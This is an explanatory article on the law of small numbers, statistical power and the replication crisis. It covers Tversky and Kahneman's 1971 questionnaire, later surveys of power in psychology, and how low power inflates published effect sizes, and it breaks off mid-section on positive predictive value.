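# The law of small numbers, statistical power and the replication crisis

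## Statistical power and the 1971 questionnaire

The law of small numbers is an ironic name for the common mistake of expecting a small random sample to resemble its population about as closely as a large sample would. Tversky and Kahneman (1971) named the mistake in *Belief in the law of small numbers*, after a questionnaire showed them that research psychologists make it too, despite their statistical training. It matters for science because researchers decide how many people or animals to study. Those who trust small samples too much tend to run studies that are too small to detect the effect in question, and then misread the results. Statisticians use a quantity called statistical power to measure the risk of missing an effect. Low power features prominently in explanations of the replication crisis, the discovery in the 2010s that many published findings, in psychology and other fields,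 did not hold up in replications (new tests with independent data).

### The first question

The questionnaire went to people at a meeting of the Mathematical Psychology Group and at a meeting of the American Psychological Association. Its best-known question runs roughly as follows. You have tested 20 people and found a significant result that supports your theory, with z = 2.23. You now test 10 more. How likely are these 10, taken alone, to give a significant result on a one-tailed test?

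The median answer was .85. A reasonable answer is about .48, and only 9 of the 84 respondents gave anything between .40 and .60.

Explaining the .48 requires a few terms. A researcher usually starts from the null hypothesis, the assumption that there is no effect, and asks how surprising the data would be if it were true. The z in the question measures this. It is the sample's average divided by its standard error, which is the typical distance by which chance alone moves the average of a sample of that size. If there were no effect, chance would produce a z at least 2.23 from zero, in either direction, in about 2.6% of studies. That percentage is the p-value. By convention, a result is statistically significant when the p-value is below 5%. A two-tailed test counts extreme results in both directions and requires a z more than 1.96 from zero. A one-tailed test counts only those in the predicted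 direction, so z has to pass only 1.645.

The value of z depends on both how large the effect is and how many people took part. An effect size measures only the first. One common measure, d, expresses a difference in standard deviations, which describe how much individuals vary. In this example d is 2.23 divided by √20, or 0.50. Another measure, the correlation r, runs from −1 to 1 and is 0 when two things have no linear relation.

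Suppose that the true effect is exactly what the first 20 people showed. Since z grows with the square root of the sample size, halving the sample multiplies the expected z by √½, and 2.23 × √½ = 1.58. This is slightly below the threshold of 1.645. The actual result will vary around 1.58 because of sampling error, the chance difference between a sample's result and the true value. On the z scale, results vary with a standard deviation of 1, so the probability of a result above 1.645 is the share of a bell curve centred on 1.58 that lies above that threshold, which is .473.

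That figure is the power of the second study, the probability that it will give a significant result if an effect of a stated size exists. Tversky and Kahneman thought a Bayesian calculation was easier to justify, because nobody knows that the true effect equals the observed one. If every effect size is considered equally plausible beforehand, the probability of a significant result is .478. A researcher who initially favoured the null hypothesis should estimate a lower probability.

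Someone with strong independent grounds for expecting a large effect could defend an answer above .48. But for ten people to give an 85% chance, the true effect would have to be about 0.85 standard deviations, and the data in hand show 0.50. With an effect of 0.50, the second group would need about 29 people. Recent evidence, if anything, supports a lower answer. *How Replicable Are Statistically Significant Findings?* (2026) puts the expected chance of a second significant result in the same direction at .40 for published findings with a p-value of .01, which is stronger initial evidence than in the question. The comparison is loose because that estimate describes published literatures, not a repeat at half the original size.

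### The belief behind the answers

Tversky and Kahneman called their explanation the representation hypothesis. It holds that people see a random sample as highly representative of its population, meaning similar to it in every essential respect. People therefore expect two samples from the same population to resemble each other, and the population, more closely than sampling theory predicts.

People also tend to think that chance corrects itself, which has the same effect. In the gambler's fallacy, for example, a run of heads seems to make tails due. In one of the paper's examples, the eighth graders in a city have a mean IQ of 100, and the first child in a random sample of 50 has an IQ of 150. Asked what mean to expect for the whole sample, many people say 100, as if the other 49 children would make up for the first. The right answer is 101, because the other 49 should average 100 and the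 first child's extra 50 points, spread over 50 children, add one. In a larger sample those extra points would raise the mean by less, but the other scores still shouldn't be expected to cancel them.

The law of large numbers is a theorem that guarantees that very large samples will closely resemble their population. The law of small numbers is the mistaken belief that small samples will too.

A scientist who held this belief might watch five infants choose between two toys, see four of them pick the same one, and feel fairly sure of a real preference. But if infants have no preference, a split at least that lopsided has probability 3/8, so the result would fail a significance test and no journal would accept it as evidence. Significance tests thus give some protection against false positives, which are significant results where there is no effect. Tversky and Kahneman pointed out that researchers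 had no comparable safeguard against false negatives, where the effect is real but the study fails to detect it.

In their example of how a false negative comes about, a psychologist studies whether people with a greater need for achievement get better grades. He expects a correlation of .35, finds in a table that this would be just significant with a sample of 33, and recruits 33 people. Even if his guess is exactly right, sampling error will put the correlation in his sample below .35 about half the time, and whenever it falls noticeably below, the result is not significant. His power is therefore about .50. To get power of .80 he would need a little over 60 people, nearly twice as many.

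The habit seems to have been widespread. In a 1962 survey of one journal, the statistician Jacob Cohen had found an average power of .48 for medium-sized effects, which is about what the habit would produce. Tversky and Kahneman called the practice self-defeating. They saw that low power leads to missed discoveries and, citing a 1969 analysis by Overall, warned that it also leaves a large proportion of false positives among published significant results.

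### How respondents judged replications

Several of the questions concerned replication, and here the belief led respondents to be too harsh.

In one of them, a doctoral student has run a long experiment on 40 animals and analysed many variables. The only notable result is a surprising before-and-after comparison with t = 2.70. (The t statistic replaces z when the researcher has to estimate the standard deviation from the sample.) Should the student replicate the result before publishing, and with how many animals? Of 75 respondents, 66 said yes, and the median recommendation was 20 animals. If the second sample had the same mean and variance as the first, 20 animals would give t = 1.88, and the student's chance of a significant result would be only slightly better than even. The respondents apparently did not notice that their advice was a gamble.

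In the next question, the student had followed this advice and obtained t = 1.24, a result in the same direction but not significant. No respondents chose to pool the results and publish the conclusion as fact. Twenty-six would report a tentative finding, 21 would run another group, and 30, the largest number, would look for an explanation of the difference between the two groups of animals.

The difference between the two results needed very little explanation. The effect in the replication was about two-thirds as large as the original, and a test of the difference gives t = .53, which is far from significant. Pooling all 60 animals gives a t of about 2.9, so the combined evidence is slightly stronger than it was before the supposed failure. Respondents did have one good reason to distrust the finding as a whole, because the student had picked the original result out of many analyses. But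 that didn't justify looking for what made the second group of animals different from the first, which Tversky and Kahneman thought was almost certainly an attempt to explain noise.

A similar double standard appeared when Tversky and Kahneman asked about two studies of 15 people each. The first had found t = 2.46, a result the respondent was to consider implausible. Respondents then gave the highest t in the second study that they would still call a failure to replicate, and a majority regarded 1.70 as a failure. Yet the two studies together give a t of about 3.00, so the same data that lowered confidence in the result as a separate replication would have raised it as part of a single experiment with 30 people.

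Tversky and Kahneman therefore advised that, contrary to common belief, a replication often needs a larger sample than the original. If the student takes the first result at face value and will accept a 10% risk of a t below 1.70, he needs about 50 animals, more than he started with. If the original t had been 2.20, he would need about 75.

The last of these questions was about a pattern of results rather than a single one. A researcher has measured 20 variables on 100 people, which gives 190 correlations. Twenty-seven are significant, with an average size of .31, and they make good theoretical sense. Respondents estimated how many of the 27 would be significant again in an exact replication with 40 people, and their median answer was 18. With 40 people, a correlation has to reach about .31 to be significant, which is the average of the original 27. Even if every correlation came out exactly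 the same, only 13 or 14 would be significant. They would also tend to drop in a new sample, because they were selected for being high and some were high partly by luck. Tversky and Kahneman considered 8 to 10 a generous estimate. Even with no real correlations, 190 tests would give nine or ten significant results on average.

This answer is odder than the others because eighteen is more than one would find by drawing 40 people at random from the original 100 and recomputing the correlations. Respondents therefore expected a new, smaller sample to do better than a subset of the old one, which even the law of small numbers does not predict. They seem to have treated significance as a property of the correlation itself that would hold in any new study, regardless of sample size.

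Researchers see samples disagree all the time, but according to Tversky and Kahneman, this experience does not correct the bias because a believer finds a causal explanation for each disagreement (different animals, a different laboratory, a subtler theory) and so never recognises sampling error at work. They also held that the bias is an honest one. Wishful thinking would explain why a researcher rejects the null hypothesis too early, which is gratifying, but not why the same researcher loses a cherished hypothesis to an undersized study, which is infuriating.

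### Remedies, and the limits of the evidence

Tversky and Kahneman mainly recommended that researchers calculate power before every study instead of trusting intuition. Using a reasonable assumption about the effect size, researchers would often find that a study was not worth running without, say, four times the sample. Tversky and Kahneman also wanted them to publish the power, since readers cannot interpret a non-significant result without knowing how likely the study was to detect an effect. Every report should include effect sizes too, because they considered an observed effect a fair guide to what a replication would find, whereas the replication's significance depends on its sample size.

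They also recommended confidence intervals. A 95% confidence interval is a range around an estimate, calculated so that such ranges contain the true value in 95% of studies. For the experiment in the first question, it runs from about 0.06 to 0.94 standard deviations, or from almost no effect to a very large one. A researcher who saw that range would find it harder to answer .85.

Tversky and Kahneman were less hopeful about training. Students could draw repeated samples from a known population and see how much the averages vary, with no opportunity to explain the variation away. But the gambler's fallacy persists despite much contrary experience, and the mathematical psychologists at the first meeting had done practically no better than the general audience at the second.

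The questionnaire is weak evidence. Its respondents were two small groups who happened to attend a session, and Tversky and Kahneman did not claim that either was representative. They reported medians and counts but no statistical tests of the answers. Syed (2023), in *Should we believe in the “belief in the law of small numbers”?*, called the article "shockingly sparse" on method, sample and findings, and noted that each problem used only one sample size. This is a real gap, because nobody can tell from a single sample size whether respondents ignored the number or misjudged its effect.

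### Later tests of the same intuitions

The most direct follow-up with researchers is *Researchers' Intuitions About Power in Psychological Research* (Bakker, Hartgerink and colleagues, 2016). Its first survey was sent to authors from ten psychology journals, and 291 completed it. On average, they expected an effect of d = 0.39, considered about 35 people per group sufficient, and wanted power of .80. These answers are inconsistent, because a study with that effect and sample size has power of .35, and reaching .80 would take 105 people per group. Just under half of those who described how they chose a sample size mentioned a power analysis. Others cited a rule of thumb, such as 20 people per condition, or common practice in their field.

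People might have recited .80 because textbooks recommend it, so a second survey asked 214 researchers to estimate power directly. Each saw one total sample size, split between two groups, and three possible effect sizes.

| Total sample | d = 0.20: true power | estimate | d = 0.50: true power | estimate | d = 0.80: true power | estimate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 40 | .09 | .24 | .34 | .46 | .69 | .66 |
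| 80 | .14 | .34 | .60 | .58 | .94 | .77 |
| 160 | .24 | .50 | .88 | .74 | above .99 | .88 |

The 1971 result holds up well for small effects, where 89% of respondents overestimated power. Respondents' average estimate of the sample needed to detect a small effect with power of .80 was 216 people, but the correct number is 788. For large effects, they underestimated power in the larger studies and asked for 77 people when 52 would be enough. They were nearly right about the sample required for medium effects (124 against 128), perhaps because many had seen that number in a textbook.

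So these researchers underrate how steeply power depends on the size of the effect, which is not quite the same as a general faith in small samples. The error matters most when effects are small, as they often are in psychology. Researchers with more publications or higher self-rated statistical knowledge did not have better intuitions about small effects, which is consistent with what Tversky and Kahneman had seen among mathematical psychologists. Response rates were low, at 26% and 13%, and Bakker and colleagues suspected that people who know about power were more likely to reply, in which case researchers' intuitions are generally worse than the survey found.

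The overestimates are also milder than in 1971. With a medium effect and 40 people, respondents were off by about 12 percentage points, while the median answer to the 1971 question was off by 37. One difference is that the 1971 respondents were told the first study had been significant, a word many researchers read too much into. *Inferences of p-values, statistically significant results, and confidence intervals* (Lytsy, Johansson and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 55 studies with more than 15,000 participants. One recurring error was the "replication fallacy", the belief that a p-value of .05 implies a 95% chance of success next time. The 1971 median of .85 may come partly from this confusion about p-values rather than from intuition about samples, but the questionnaire cannot separate the two.

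Van den Akker, Wicherts and colleagues (2023) also tested the harsh verdicts on replications, in *How do psychology researchers interpret the results of multiple replication studies?* In 2022 they asked 1,334 researchers to imagine a theory with even odds of being true and four replications, each with power of .50, and to say how likely the theory was if two of the four were significant. A true theory produces any particular pattern of two successes and two failures with probability .50⁴, or .0625. A false theory produces it with probability .05² × .95², or about .0023, because it needs two false positives and two correct negatives. The probability that the theory is true should therefore rise to about 97%. The average answer was 47%, so respondents thought that a result which strongly favours the theory barely changed its probability.

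That resembles the case of the t of 1.70, but the other answers fit the parallel less well. When all four replications failed, average belief fell only to 24%, where the calculation gives 7%. When all four succeeded, it rose only to 71%. These researchers changed their beliefs too little in both cases, whereas Tversky and Kahneman had said that their respondents drew too much certainty from data. Suspicion may explain part of the caution, since the 97% assumes that nobody manipulated the results, and participants who had such practices in mind believed less.

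Researchers today know that sample size is important. When *Challenging the N-Heuristic* surveyed 215 psychological scientists, they rated a large sample highest among nine possible signs that a study will replicate. But researchers can know this and still have no sense of how large a sample needs to be. Bishop, Thompson and Parker (2022), in *Can we shift belief in the ‘Law of Small Numbers’?*, tried to teach that sense, using much the same method that the 1971 paper had suggested with some doubt.

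The 100 participants, mostly students and graduates in the life or social sciences, played a game with simulated experiments. The treatment had a true effect of d = 0.3 in half the trials and no effect in the rest. Each trial began with 10 data points per group, and players could say at once whether the treatment had an effect or wait as the sample repeatedly doubled, up to 320. They earned money for correct answers. Players improved over 80 trials, and the 38% who said they had learned to wait for more data did best.

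What people learned from the simulation training did not carry over to a written quiz. On the six questions about sample size, the two halves of the sample averaged 1.7 and 1.96 correct answers before training, barely above the 1.5 expected from guessing, and they did no better afterwards. Some of the errors were also unexpected. Asked whether a set of animals had been poisoned, most people wanted to test more of them when the sample was 10, which was right, but also when it was 160 and the evidence was already overwhelming. Faith in small samples cannot explain that second answer, though inattention to sample size can. Bishop and colleagues concluded that simulation probably needs to be combined with explicit instruction.

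A registered replication of the 1971 questionnaire could help to settle which description is better. Hong and Feldman planned one, and Peer Community in Registered Reports, a platform that reviews studies before anyone collects the data, approved the plan in June 2023. Syed, who handled the review, knew of no earlier replication. The plan covered seven of the original problems, reworded for members of the American public. According to Rao (2023), in *Stage 1 Review*, different participants would see the same problem with different sample sizes. The first question would describe 20 people and then 10, 200 and then 100, or 2,000 and then 1,000. Hong and Feldman dropped the question about a failure to replicate, partly because lay people could not be expected to judge a value of t, as they explained in *Reply to PCIRR decision letter #410*. The design would show whether the public's answers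 depend on sample size at all, but it would not test trained researchers, whose answers were the surprise of the original study.

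## Surveys of power from 1962 to the present

Cohen's survey, which Tversky and Kahneman cited in 1971, was the first attempt to estimate the statistical power of published psychology studies. Other researchers have since done similar surveys of dozens of journals, and the estimates for psychology hardly changed for about fifty years.

### Cohen's method

Cohen surveyed the 1960 volume of the *Journal of Abnormal and Social Psychology*. According to *READER’S DIGEST*, the psychologist Ulrich Schimmack's summary of Cohen's paper, 72 of the volume's 78 articles contained a total of 4,829 significance tests. Many of these were incidental, so Cohen kept only the 2,088 tests, from 70 articles, that bore on a hypothesis of real interest.

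The power of a test depends on the threshold for significance, the sample size and the true effect. The first two are in the published article, but nobody knows the true effect, so Cohen assumed it. He calculated the power of each test three times, for a small effect (d = 0.25), a medium one (0.50) and a large one (1.00), and then averaged the results within each article. The average sample was 68 people. With 68 people in two equal groups, the power is about .17 for the small effect, .52 for the medium and .98 for the large.

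Mean power across all 70 articles was .18 for small effects, .48 for medium effects and .83 for large effects. The mean for large effects is well below the .98 that a study of 68 people would have, because many studies had far fewer people.

A mean of .48 means that about half of the tests would have succeeded if every effect had been medium-sized. Their true chance of success depends on the actual effects, and if most of these were large, the tests would have had a good chance of detecting them. Most of the articles did report significant results, but Cohen argued that this would be evidence of large effects only if published research were representative of all research. He thought it plainly wasn't, since researchers tend to submit their successes and editors tend to prefer them. Publishing or reporting significant results in preference to others is called selection for significance. Cohen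 also thought that a medium effect was an optimistic assumption, because imprecise measurement makes effects look smaller than they are.

Comparing Cohen's 1962 figures with later ones can mislead, because he afterwards changed his benchmarks for effect size. His new values for d were 0.20, 0.50 and 0.80, and only the medium one was the same as before. For correlations, the medium value changed too. *Statistical Rituals* (Gigerenzer, 2018) gives the 1962 values of r as .2, .4 and .6, whereas *A Power Primer* (Cohen, 1992) uses .10, .30 and .50. With 68 people, power is about .93 for the old medium correlation and .70 for the new one. The medium figures are therefore the best ones to compare across decades, but they are strictly comparable only for differences between means.

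### The same journal in 1984

Cohen recommended larger samples and routine power calculations. In 1969 he published a handbook of tables so that anyone who had taken an introductory statistics course could do the calculations. In *Do studies of statistical power have an effect on the power of studies?*, Sedlmeier and Gigerenzer (1989) checked whether these efforts had raised power. They examined the 1984 volume of the journal Cohen had surveyed, by then called the *Journal of Abnormal Psychology*. Median power for a medium effect had fallen from .46 in 1960 to .37. Of 64 experiments, two mentioned power and none estimated it.

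Most of the fall came from stricter significance thresholds. Roughly half of the 1984 articles ran several tests and tightened the threshold to allow for that, a practice Cohen had not found in the 1960 volume. At the usual 5% threshold, the 1984 median was .44, about the same as before.

There is a sound reason to use a stricter threshold when a study runs several tests, because the risk of at least one false positive rises with each test. The threshold, alpha, is the risk of a false positive in a single test where there is no effect. Over five independent tests at 5%, again with no effect, the risk of at least one false positive is 1 − .95⁵, or 23%. A common remedy is to divide alpha by the number of tests, which here gives 1% for each.

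A stricter significance level lowers power. With two groups of 30 people and a true effect of d = 0.50, the expected z is d × √(n/2), where n is the size of each group, or 0.50 × √15 = 1.94. At the 5% level z has to exceed 1.96, so the study has slightly less than an even chance of a significant result. At the 1% level z has to exceed 2.58, and power falls to about a quarter. By Cohen's tables, power of .80 would require 95 people per group at the 1% level, compared with 64 at the 5% level. Researchers in 1984 were taking more care over false positives without enlarging their samples to compensate, so they made false negatives more likely.

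Cohen (1990) recalled that when he was a student, any sample under 30 counted as small and needed special statistical methods. A fellow student used only 20 people per group in his dissertation to show that he had mastered these methods.

Sedlmeier and Gigerenzer also found seven articles whose authors had predicted no effect and treated a non-significant result as confirmation. The median power of those tests for a medium effect was .25. Such a test will miss a medium effect 75% of the time, and it will give a non-significant result 95% of the time if there is no effect. A non-significant result is therefore weak evidence of no effect. If the two possibilities were equally likely beforehand, it raises the probability of no effect only to .95 / (.95 + .75), or 56%.

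Joseph Rossi reached the same conclusion from a survey of the 1982 volumes. Cohen (1988), in *Statistical Power Analysis for the Behavioral Sciences*, described an early version of the survey, which covered 142 articles in the two journals that had succeeded the original one. Mean power for medium effects, adjusted for the changed benchmarks, was slightly above .50. Rossi's full survey, published in 1990, covered 221 articles in three journals, and the mean was .57.

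Power was higher in fields where participants are easy to find, such as education, mass communication and marketing. In surveys from the 1970s and early 1980s, power for medium effects reached .84 in a sociology journal and .89 in a marketing journal. Sociologists and market researchers presumably have much the same intuitions about chance as psychologists, so those intuitions alone probably don't explain the difference in power.

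The surveys that Gigerenzer reviews extend into the 2010s. Smaldino and McElreath (2016) pooled 44 reviews from the social and behavioural sciences and found an average power of .24 for an effect of d = 0.20, with no improvement over half a century. Szucs and Ioannidis (2017) analysed 3,801 articles in psychology and cognitive neuroscience from 2011 to 2014 and found median power of .12, .44 and .73 for small, medium and large effects. The figure for medium effects is almost the same as Cohen's in 1962.

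### Signs of a rise since about 2015

More recent work has found that sample sizes, at least, have grown. *Increasing Sample Sizes in Psychology over Time* covers 3,176 studies in six journals. The median sample was 40 in 1995, 56.5 in 2006 and 122.5 in 2019.

If studies with these median sample sizes had compared two equal groups, their power to detect a medium effect would have been about .34 in 1995, .45 in 2006 and .78 in 2019. These figures are only illustrative, since many studies use other designs, but the last is close to the conventional target of .80. For 2019, the same calculation gives power of about .20 for a small effect (d = 0.20) and .57 for d = 0.39, the average effect that researchers told Bakker and colleagues they expected. The typical study in these journals can therefore now detect a medium effect fairly reliably, but it is still unlikely to detect the small effects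 that researchers misjudge most.

In the largest recent study, *One Decade Into the Replication Crisis, How Have Psychological Results Changed?*, Bogdan (2025) extracted p-values from 240,355 psychology articles published between 2004 and 2024 and calculated the share of significant results that were "fragile", meaning between .01 and .05. Higher power tends to produce lower p-values, so this share should be about 46% when power is .50 and about 26% when it is .80. The actual share fell from 32% before the replication crisis to just over 26% in 2024, and it fell in every subfield.

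This does not prove that psychology now has power of .80. By the same reasoning, the earlier 32% would imply power of about .73 in the 2000s, which is very hard to reconcile with the surveys. The method probably overestimates power because an article's p-values come from many kinds of tests, including some of very obvious effects, and tests with high power produce a disproportionate share of significant results. Researchers might also have become less inclined to push results past the significance threshold, which would reduce the fragile share without any change in power. The figures are therefore some evidence that power has risen, but much weaker evidence of its level.

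Sample sizes support the same reading. In *How Psychological Study Results Have Changed Since the Replication Crisis Began* (Association for Psychological Science), Bogdan reports that the median sample in social psychology stayed around 80 to 100 people for most of the decade from 2004 and has since reached about 250. Samples in other fields are 50% to 100% larger than they were ten years ago. The steep rise began around 2015, when psychologists were arguing about failed replications and online platforms had made participants cheap to recruit.

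### Why the warnings failed for so long

In 1988 Cohen thought it was "just a matter of time" before researchers took power into account, since the t test had taken more than three decades to come into general use. But in 1992 he wrote that it was "not at all clear" why they still ignored it. Others have offered three main explanations.

Tversky and Kahneman argued that researchers skip the power calculation because they intuitively feel that their sample is big enough. The measured misjudgements of power for small effects fit this explanation well. It also explains why researchers might ignore a warning, since those who don't doubt their sample size see no reason to calculate power.

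Kahneman himself relied on underpowered studies in *Thinking, Fast and Slow* (2011), where he told readers that they had to accept the main findings on social priming. This is the idea that incidental cues, such as words associated with old age, change people's behaviour without their noticing. In 2017 Schimmack and two colleagues criticised the evidence for it in a post on Schimmack's blog, and Kahneman replied in a comment that he had "placed too much faith in underpowered studies". He acknowledged the irony, given the subject of his first paper with Tversky, and said he had failed to internalise the paper's message.

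Kahneman explained that he had known the samples were small but was impressed that so many laboratories agreed. He later saw that this agreement should have worried him. If ten studies each have power of .50, the chance that all ten succeed is .50¹⁰, or about one in a thousand, even when the effect is real. Unanimous success among small studies therefore suggests that some failures went unreported. Kahneman's mistake was partly about samples and partly about selection for significance, which the 1971 questionnaire did not cover.

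Gigerenzer puts more of the blame on teaching. Ronald Fisher's method tested a null hypothesis without specifying an alternative, so power could not be calculated. Jerzy Neyman and Egon Pearson required two specified hypotheses, and wanted researchers to balance the risks of both kinds of error before collecting data. Gigerenzer argues that psychology's textbook writers, from the 1940s on, merged these rival theories into a routine he calls the null ritual, in which researchers set up a hypothesis of no difference, reject it at 5%, and always follow this same procedure. The routine left out power, which J. P. Guilford called "too difficult to discuss" in his popular textbook in 1956. The American Psychological Association first told authors to take power seriously in its 1994 publication manual, but did not explain how.

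His main argument against a purely strategic explanation is that low power hurts the researcher. Someone who badly wants a significant result should design a study that is likely to produce one, but the surveys show that psychologists' studies have no better than an even chance of doing so. He also describes how many authors insisted on keeping routine p-values after the journal editor Geoffrey Loftus discouraged them in 1993, even though Loftus would judge their papers.

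Ignorance of power can't fully explain why it stayed low, because the concept did enter the curriculum. Cohen noted in 1988 that popular graduate textbooks had begun to give it at least some space, and he had heard that some major funders required power analyses. Yet median power for medium effects was still .44 a quarter of a century after his 1962 survey.

Bakker, van Dijk and Wicherts (2012), in *The Rules of the Game Called Psychological Science*, argued that low power can pay. Their point is that a researcher with a fixed supply of participants can run several small studies in place of one large one. Suppose there are 200 people, and compare one study of all 200 with five studies of 40, each with two equal groups:

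| True effect | One study: chance of a significant result | Five studies: chance of at least one | Five studies: average number significant |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | .05 | .23 | 0.25 |
| d = 0.20 | .29 | .39 | 0.47 |
| d = 0.50 | .94 | .87 | 1.7 |

If the effect is small, the five small studies are more likely than the large one to produce a publishable result. If the effect is medium, the large study is more likely to produce at least one, but the small studies produce almost twice as many on average. If there is no effect, splitting the sample more than quadruples the chance of a publishable false positive. These comparisons assume that failed studies do the researcher no harm, which is roughly true if they go unpublished.

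This answers much of Gigerenzer's argument, because low power hurts a researcher only if each study has to succeed. Gigerenzer accepts the arithmetic for small effects but doubts that many researchers reason this way, given how little they think about power. He concedes that good experiences could reinforce the habit anyway. A researcher who has never heard of power can still notice that quick, small studies lead to papers. Incentives can also explain why researchers who set out to confirm a null hypothesis run low-powered studies, since low power works to their advantage.

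There is some evidence that journals rewarded small studies. In a study of sample sizes in personality journals from 1980 to 2017, Kossmeier, Vilsmeier and colleagues cite earlier findings that journals with higher impact factors tended to publish smaller studies. Bogdan finds that top journals also used to publish weaker results, but that this has since reversed.

In a 2020 study that bears on all three explanations, Bakker, Veldkamp and colleagues compared research plans written on forms that recommended a formal power analysis with plans written on forms that gave no guidance about sample size. Of the plans written with the recommendation, 72% based their sample size on a power analysis, compared with 45% of the others. But the planned samples were no larger, with a median of 90.5 people with the recommendation and 126 without it.

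Making researchers calculate power should have enlarged samples if faulty intuition were the whole problem, but the calculation needs an assumed effect size, which the researcher supplies. For power of .80 with two groups, an assumed d of 0.50 requires 128 people, 0.60 requires 90 and 0.80 only 52, so a modestly optimistic assumption can justify whatever sample the budget allows. Most of the analyses assumed a medium effect, which looks much like Gigerenzer's ritual with one more step. However, the forms were not assigned at random, and the people who used them may have differed from others in their topics and budgets, so the comparison can't isolate the effect of the recommendation.

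Cost probably deserves more attention than it gets in any of the three explanations. Power was highest in the fields with plentiful participants, and psychology's samples grew when recruitment moved online. Bogdan finds that fragile results remain more common in work on infants, hormones and clinical treatments, where each participant is expensive. Fragile results are also slightly more common in articles from the highest-ranked universities, and the choice of costly topics and methods accounts for about two-thirds of that link.

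## How low power inflates effects, and the 2013 neuroscience study

Low power makes researchers more likely to miss real effects and to overestimate the ones they find. A small study often reaches significance only when sampling error exaggerates the effect, so if journals publish mostly significant results, published effects will be too large on average. This is called effect inflation, or the winner's curse, and it can happen without any misconduct.

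### A worked example

Suppose a treatment has a true effect of d = 0.30 and many laboratories test it, each with two groups of 28 people. The standard error of each estimate is about √(2/28), or 0.267, so the estimates form a bell curve centred on 0.30 with that standard deviation. An estimate is significant if it is more than 1.96 standard errors from zero, which here means above 0.52 (or below −0.52, in the wrong direction). About 20% of the estimates exceed 0.52, so power is about .20.

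A laboratory that measured the effect exactly right would report 0.30, which is not significant. Those that get a significant result in the right direction have all overestimated the effect by at least 0.22. Their average estimate is the mean of the part of the bell curve above the threshold:

0.30 + 0.267 × (0.281 / 0.201) = 0.67

Here 0.201 is the share of the curve's area above the threshold, and 0.281 is the height of a standard bell curve at that point. The average significant estimate is more than twice the true effect.

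With 175 people per group, the threshold falls to 0.21. About 80% of the estimates now pass it, including many that are slightly too low, and they average 0.34. The same calculation for other sample sizes, still with a true effect of 0.30, gives:

| People per group | Power | Smallest significant estimate | Average significant estimate (right direction) | Share of significant estimates with the wrong sign |
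|---|---|---|---|---|
| 11 | .11 | 0.84 | 1.04 | 3.6% |
| 28 | .20 | 0.52 | 0.67 | 0.5% |
| 86 | .50 | 0.30 | 0.42 | under 0.01% |
| 175 | .80 | 0.21 | 0.34 | under 0.01% |

At a power of .50, the smallest estimate that reaches significance equals the true effect. With any less power, every significant estimate in the right direction is an overestimate.

Gelman and Carlin (2014), in *Beyond Power Calculations*, proposed that researchers calculate both kinds of distortion for their own studies. They call overestimation a Type M (magnitude) error and a significant result in the wrong direction a Type S (sign) error. Type M errors become a problem when power is below .50, and Type S errors when it is below .10.

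One of their examples is a 2007 study of 2,972 people, which reported that 56% of the most attractive parents' first children were girls, compared with 48% for everyone else. The 8-percentage-point difference was significant (p = .015), with a standard error of 3.3 points. But earlier research on sex ratios had mostly found differences of around one point or less. If the true difference were one point, a significant result from this study would have the wrong sign 19% of the time and would be about eight times too large on average. If the true difference were 0.3 points, a significant result would have the wrong sign about 40% of the time and would be about 25 times too large on average. A sample of almost 3,000 can therefore be far too small if the effect is tiny.

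A researcher could easily miss this with an ordinary power calculation. If they took the observed 8 points as the true effect, they would calculate a power of about .68 and find little wrong with the study. Gelman and Carlin therefore insist that the assumed effect come from outside the study.

Critics object to this reliance on an assumed effect because a sceptic can make almost any significant result look exaggerated by assuming a small enough effect. *Rethinking Type S and Type M Errors* argues that the two measures are useful in teaching but not for designing or interpreting studies. It recommends reporting either the smallest estimate that could have been significant (0.52 in the example with 28 per group) or an estimate adjusted for selection.

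*‘Low power’ and an all too standard error* (2026) argues that an estimate above 0.52 from a study with 28 people per group is some evidence that the true effect is larger than 0.30. Only a fifth of such studies would give an estimate that high if the true effect were 0.30, and even fewer would if it were smaller. The calculation of inflation treats 0.30 as known, so it is only as good as the grounds for that number. Those grounds were strong in the sex-ratio case, but there may be none for a new effect. The post's argument applies only to a study that would have been reported whatever it found, because, as it notes, the usual error probabilities no longer hold once a procedure reports only significant results.

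*Publication bias impacts on effect size, statistical power, and magnitude (Type M) and sign (Type S) errors* estimated the size of the problem in ecology. It used meta-analyses, which pool the results of several studies of one question, and corrected the pooled effects for publication bias. Average power to detect the corrected effects was .15, significant estimates were about four times too large, and 8% of them had the wrong sign. The worked example would suggest less overestimation: if every study had power of .15, significant estimates would be about 2.7 times too large. The difference is probably because power varies between studies, and inflation rises very steeply where power is lowest.

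### The 1971 advice about effect sizes

Tversky and Kahneman had called an observed effect "a reasonable estimate" of what a replication would find. This is correct when there is no selection, because the laboratories' estimates then average 0.30 whatever their sample size. Any one estimate may be far off, but it is as likely to be too low as too high.

Selecting only significant results makes the average estimate too large. When the true effect is 0.30, significant results from groups of 28 average 0.67, while replications of them would average 0.30 if all were reported. The effect would seem to shrink by more than half even if every study were honest and every replication exact. Replication projects have tended to find smaller effects than the original studies.

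Tversky and Kahneman understood the mechanism, so they expected the 27 significant correlations in their questionnaire to shrink in a new sample. But they applied it only to selection within a single study. Journals that prefer significant results select results in the same way across a whole literature, and the paper's advice to trust the observed effect fails there.

Inflated effects also lead researchers to plan replications that are too small. A researcher who believes the published 0.67 and wants power of .80 will recruit 35 people per group. If the true effect is 0.30, the actual power is .24, so the replication will probably fail even though the effect is real. Reaching .80 would take 175 people per group. The 1971 paper's recommendation of about 50 animals for the doctoral student has the same weakness, because it assumes the first result is an accurate estimate of the effect.

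*Reproducibility and Statistical Methodology* (2026) cites warnings going back to 1978 against planning a study around an effect estimated from preliminary data. Large replication projects have nevertheless usually calculated their power from the original studies' estimates. This is one reason *The Difference Between "Replicable" and "Not Replicable" Is Not Itself Scientifically Replicable* (2026) calls it invalid to compare a project's stated power with its success rate.

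Pooling published studies does not solve the problem either. A meta-analysis of twenty significant studies with 28 people per group would give an average effect near 0.67 with a narrow confidence interval, which makes the inflated estimate look more certain.

### How many significant results are true

Inflation concerns the size of real effects. Low power also affects how many of the significant results are real at all, as Tversky and Kahneman had warned in 1971. The usual measure is the positive predictive value (PPV), the share of significant results that reflect a true effect:

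PPV = power × R / (power × R + α)

Here α is the threshold for significance, usually .05, and R is the ratio of real to non-existent effects among those tested. In 2013 the psychologist Katherine Button and six colleagues illustrated the formula with a field in which one in five tested effects is real, so R = 0.25. Of every 100 effects tested, 20 are real and 80 are not, and with α = .05 the 80 produce four false positives. With power of .20, the 20 real effects also produce four significant results, so only half of the significant results are true. With power of .80, they produce 16, and the PPV is 80%.

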